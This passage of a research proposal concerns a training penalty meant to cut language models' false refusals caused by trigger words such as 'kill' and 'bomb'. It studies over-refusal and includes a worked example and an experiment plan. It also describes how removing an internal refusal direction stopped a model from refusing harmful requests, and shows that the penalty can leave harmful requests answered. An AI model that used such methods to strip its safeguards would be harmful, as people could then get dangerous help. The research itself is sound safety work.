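A request with a 50% chance of refusal has a score s of 0, and one with a 73% chance has a score of 1.0. Before training, the developer should check that s separates refused from answered requests much better than the single opening did.

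Because of the logarithm, s rises by 6.9 when P rises from one in a billion to one in a million, although no user would notice. Such changes could account for most of the penalty. One solution is to treat every score below −5 (a refusal chance of 0.7%) as −5. But if this floor is too high, the penalty has no effect once the model answers the training requests, even if the word still causes refusals elsewhere.

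The score could also come from inside the model. Habibi and colleagues found a refusal direction at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Removing it stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones. A score based on a request's position along this direction would not depend on how the refusal is worded. But Fel and colleagues observed that training against one direction can lead a model to rebuild the same information in other directions, so a score based on the output is a safer start.

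### The proposed loss

A word's attribution is the change in the refusal score when a neutral word takes its place:

A(w) = s(request) − average of s(request with a neutral word in place of w)

In "How do I kill a Python process?", "kill" could be replaced with "stop" or "end", which, unlike a mask, leave a normal sentence. Zhang and colleagues' neutral words, such as "garden" for "bomb", did not have to fit into a sentence, but a replacement inside a request should preserve the request's meaning. Otherwise, the penalty will also train the model to ignore real differences between requests. Averaging over several replacements makes the result depend less on any one of them.

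The full loss has three parts:

loss = answer loss on safe requests + refusal loss on harmful requests + α × average of A(w)² on safe requests

The answer loss trains the model to give helpful answers. It should include the versions with neutral words, because otherwise the model could bring A(w) to zero by refusing both versions. The refusal loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the same trigger words. The penalty does not apply to those requests, since "kill" should affect the answer to "How do I kill my neighbour?".

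The refusal loss can create false refusals. Habibi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 100 harmful requests with refusals that all began "I can't provide this", and on 100 harmless requests with answers. Their published results imply that refusals of harmful test requests rose from 74 to 97 out of 100, but also that refusals of harmless ones rose from 4 to 38. Varying the refusals' wording, or training on explanations alone as Kim and Kim did, might reduce the false refusals.

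### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot's refusal score is

s = −1.0 + a (if the request contains "kill") + e (if it mentions Python) + c (if it is about killing a person)

At the start, a is 2.0 and e and c are 0. The model refuses when s is above zero, so it refuses every request containing "kill". Training uses one safe request, about killing a Python process, and one harmful request, about killing a neighbour. The example leaves out the answer loss on the version with a neutral word to keep the arithmetic short.

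Replacing "kill" with "stop" changes the score by a, so the penalty is α × a². With α = 0.1 and a starting at 2.0, the penalty's gradient on a is 2 × 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.40. The safe request has a refusal probability of 0.73, so its gradient is 0.73 on both a and e. The harmful request's gradient is −0.27 on both a and c. With a step size of 1, the first step lowers a from 2.0 to 1.54 without the penalty and to 1.14 with it.

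After ten steps, the weights are a = 1.33, e = −2.60 and c = 1.93 without the penalty, and a = 0.49, e = −2.15 and c = 2.43 with it. The table shows the resulting scores, including scores for two requests not used in training.

| Request | At the start | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a Python process (trained, safe) | 1.0 | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| Kill my neighbour (trained, harmful) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
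| Kill a frozen app (new, safe) | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Kill a guide dog (new, harmful) | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Both models handle the training requests correctly. But the model trained without the penalty has mostly learned an exception for Python, so it still refuses to help with the frozen app. Further training would not help, because a stays near 1.33. The penalty makes the model rely less on "kill", so it answers the new safe request.

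It also answers the request about the guide dog, for the same reason. The model has learned that killing a person is harmful, but its training didn't cover animals, and "kill" was the only sign of harm it had. A penalty can therefore make the model better at handling new safe requests but worse at handling new harmful ones, unless the harmful training requests are varied enough.

Adding more safe requests to the training data would also lower a. If the data included requests about killing frozen apps, weeds and stage lights, a lower weight for "kill" would become easier to learn than a separate exception for each use. The penalty is worth having only if it achieves more than this additional data would.

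### When the word is good evidence

Some words are usually good evidence of harm. "Bomb" is the only sign of danger in "How do I make a bomb?", but it is harmless in "How do I make a bath bomb?" Penalizing the model's reliance on "bomb" in the safe request also weakens the word's effect on refusal in the harmful one, because the same weights process both.

The developer should therefore consider how people use each word. Suppose 1,000 real requests contain a certain word. If 900 of them are safe and the model refuses a fifth of those, the penalty could prevent up to 180 false refusals. If only 20 are safe, it could prevent at most 20, while putting 980 correct refusals at risk. The developer should leave such a word off the list or give it a target above zero, so that the penalty applies only to attribution above the target.

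The harmful training requests should include short ones, like the question about the bomb, and longer ones with more context. The safe requests paired with them can keep the alarming word, as in *DeShortcut-Align*, or the harmless context, as in Xue and colleagues' requests. Xue's team checked that a rewritten request was safe by having GPT-4o try to answer it, and rewrote it again if GPT-4o refused.

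### Long refusals and written reasoning

A score based on openings misses some refusals because they can begin like helpful answers. Habibi and colleagues' categories include answers that redirect the user or decline only part of a request, which can both begin this way. A penalty on openings could also teach the model to refuse in other words, which would lower the score without helping the user. The developer could add the average log-probability of several complete refusals to the score, but should still judge success by reading full answers.

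A trigger word's effect is harder to measure in the many current models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The decision to refuse may happen in the reasoning, where the word can lead the model to describe the request as dangerous. If the developer replaces the word in the request but keeps this reasoning fixed, the final answer may hardly change, and the attribution will be close to zero even though the word caused the refusal. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off reasoning in the Qwen models.

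The alternative is to let the model reason separately about each version and compare how often it refuses. This captures the word's full effect, but it is slow and noisy. With ten samples of each version and refusal rates near 50%, the estimated difference has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Training would have to use the comparison as a reward in reinforcement learning, since a sampled refusal has no gradient.

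If the model doesn't reason before answering, the penalty adds a modest amount of computation. Suppose a request has 30 tokens, its answer has 300 and a refusal opening has 3. Ordinary training processes 330 tokens. Scoring the opening for the original request and for one version with a neutral word substituted adds about 36 tokens, or 11%. Four neutral versions would add about 41%, and scoring several openings would add somewhat more. For a large model, collecting and checking the paired requests would probably take more effort than the extra computation.

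### Precedents in models that write text

A penalty on attention weights would take even less computation, and researchers have already used one in a model that generates text. In *Weigh Your Own Words*, Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write counter-narratives, which are replies that answer hate speech with arguments. Without the penalty, the model tended to focus on a word like "migrant" and write a vague reply that would fit any attack on migrants. In 200 replies rated by people, more widely spread attention was associated with more specific replies, with a correlation of 0.42.

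The researchers tried two extra losses. One was EAR, which rewards widely spread attention. The other, KLAR, gives a fixed share λ of the attention to a list of relevant words:

target for each relevant word = λ / number of relevant words

target for each other word = (1 − λ) / number of other words

If λ is 0.6 and two of the ten preceding words are relevant, each of those two has an attention target of 0.30 and each of the other eight has a target of 0.05. The loss applies at every word of the reply and grows as the model's attention moves further from these targets. In most comparisons, the models trained with these losses wrote better replies than ordinary models did, especially about groups that were missing from the training data.

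This shows that an extra loss on how a model uses words can improve generated text and can cover a whole reply instead of only its opening. But KLAR's list includes identity terms and words from stereotypes, and the loss can increase attention to them. Neither loss tries to stop a word from affecting the output. An attention penalty might also miss the mechanism behind refusals, since direct attention to harm words contributed very little to them in Qwen3.5-4B.

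Fel and colleagues' penalty on a direction inside a model is a more recent precedent, and a closer one because it limits a concept's effect on the output. Demir and colleagues' response matching is also close, but it compares whole answers. The proposed loss would compare only the chance of refusal, so the model could word its two answers differently.

### An experiment that could decide

The experiment should start with small open models that answer without written reasoning and still refuse many safe requests, such as Qwen3.5-4B and Phi-4-mini. It should also include a model with a known trigger, like the ones Kim and Kim trained. If the penalty cannot weaken an association that researchers deliberately trained into a model, it is unlikely to work on one of unknown origin.

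Refusals can have causes other than trigger words, so the cause needs checking first. Li, Yu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that had been trained to resist prompt injection. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, the model refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The experiment should therefore use single requests and confirm that replacing the trigger word makes refusal less likely.

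Each version of the model should train on the same safe and harmful requests, with the same effort spent on tuning and at least five runs. The penalized model needs several comparisons:

| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Whether the penalty and neutral versions add anything to the paired data |
| Fine-tuning that includes the neutral versions, without a penalty | Whether the penalty itself helps |
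| The same penalty on random words | Whether the choice of words matters |
| A model made less likely to refuse any request | Whether the penalty does more than reduce caution |
| GOAL, or another method that acts on whole requests | Whether a word list is worth the effort |

The second comparison is the most important because the neutral versions are extra training data. Without this comparison, a benefit from the data could look like a benefit from the penalty.

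The researchers should divide the trigger words at random, using perhaps 40 for training and keeping 20 for testing. Testing the model on new requests that contain the training words would show whether it has learned more than a few exceptions. They could then use requests with the held-out words to check whether the effect spreads to words the penalty never covered. A penalty that works only for the training words could still be useful, but someone would have to keep adding to the list.

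The safe test requests should come mainly from real users, given Shire and Kim's results with public prompts. Including XSTEST and OR-Bench would make the results comparable with earlier work. XSTEST's 250 safe requests are too few to detect a 5-point difference reliably, but 1,000 should be enough.

The harmful test requests should include some in which the trigger word is the main sign of danger, some that avoid alarming words, and some that disguise their purpose. The researchers should report results for the first kind separately, because the penalty is most likely to do damage there. People should check a sample of the judged answers, including whether the model gave real help or only stopped using its usual refusal phrases. To detect hidden reliance on trigger words, the researchers should replace them with neutral words not used in training and count how many decisions change.

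The main result should be the false refusal rate on new safe requests when all the models refuse the same share of harmful ones. A reasonable standard, set before the experiment, would be that the penalty lowers this rate by at least 5 percentage points compared with fine-tuning with the neutral versions, while the refusal rate on harmful requests whose main sign of danger is the trigger word falls by no more than 2 points.

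The idea would fail if the penalized model did no better than a model trained on the same data without the penalty. It would also fail if the penalized model's advantage disappeared when both models refused the same number of harmful requests, because the penalty would then have made the model less cautious without making it better at telling safe requests from harmful ones. If the refusal score fell but the judged refusals did not, the score might be at fault, and the experiment would be worth repeating with a better one.
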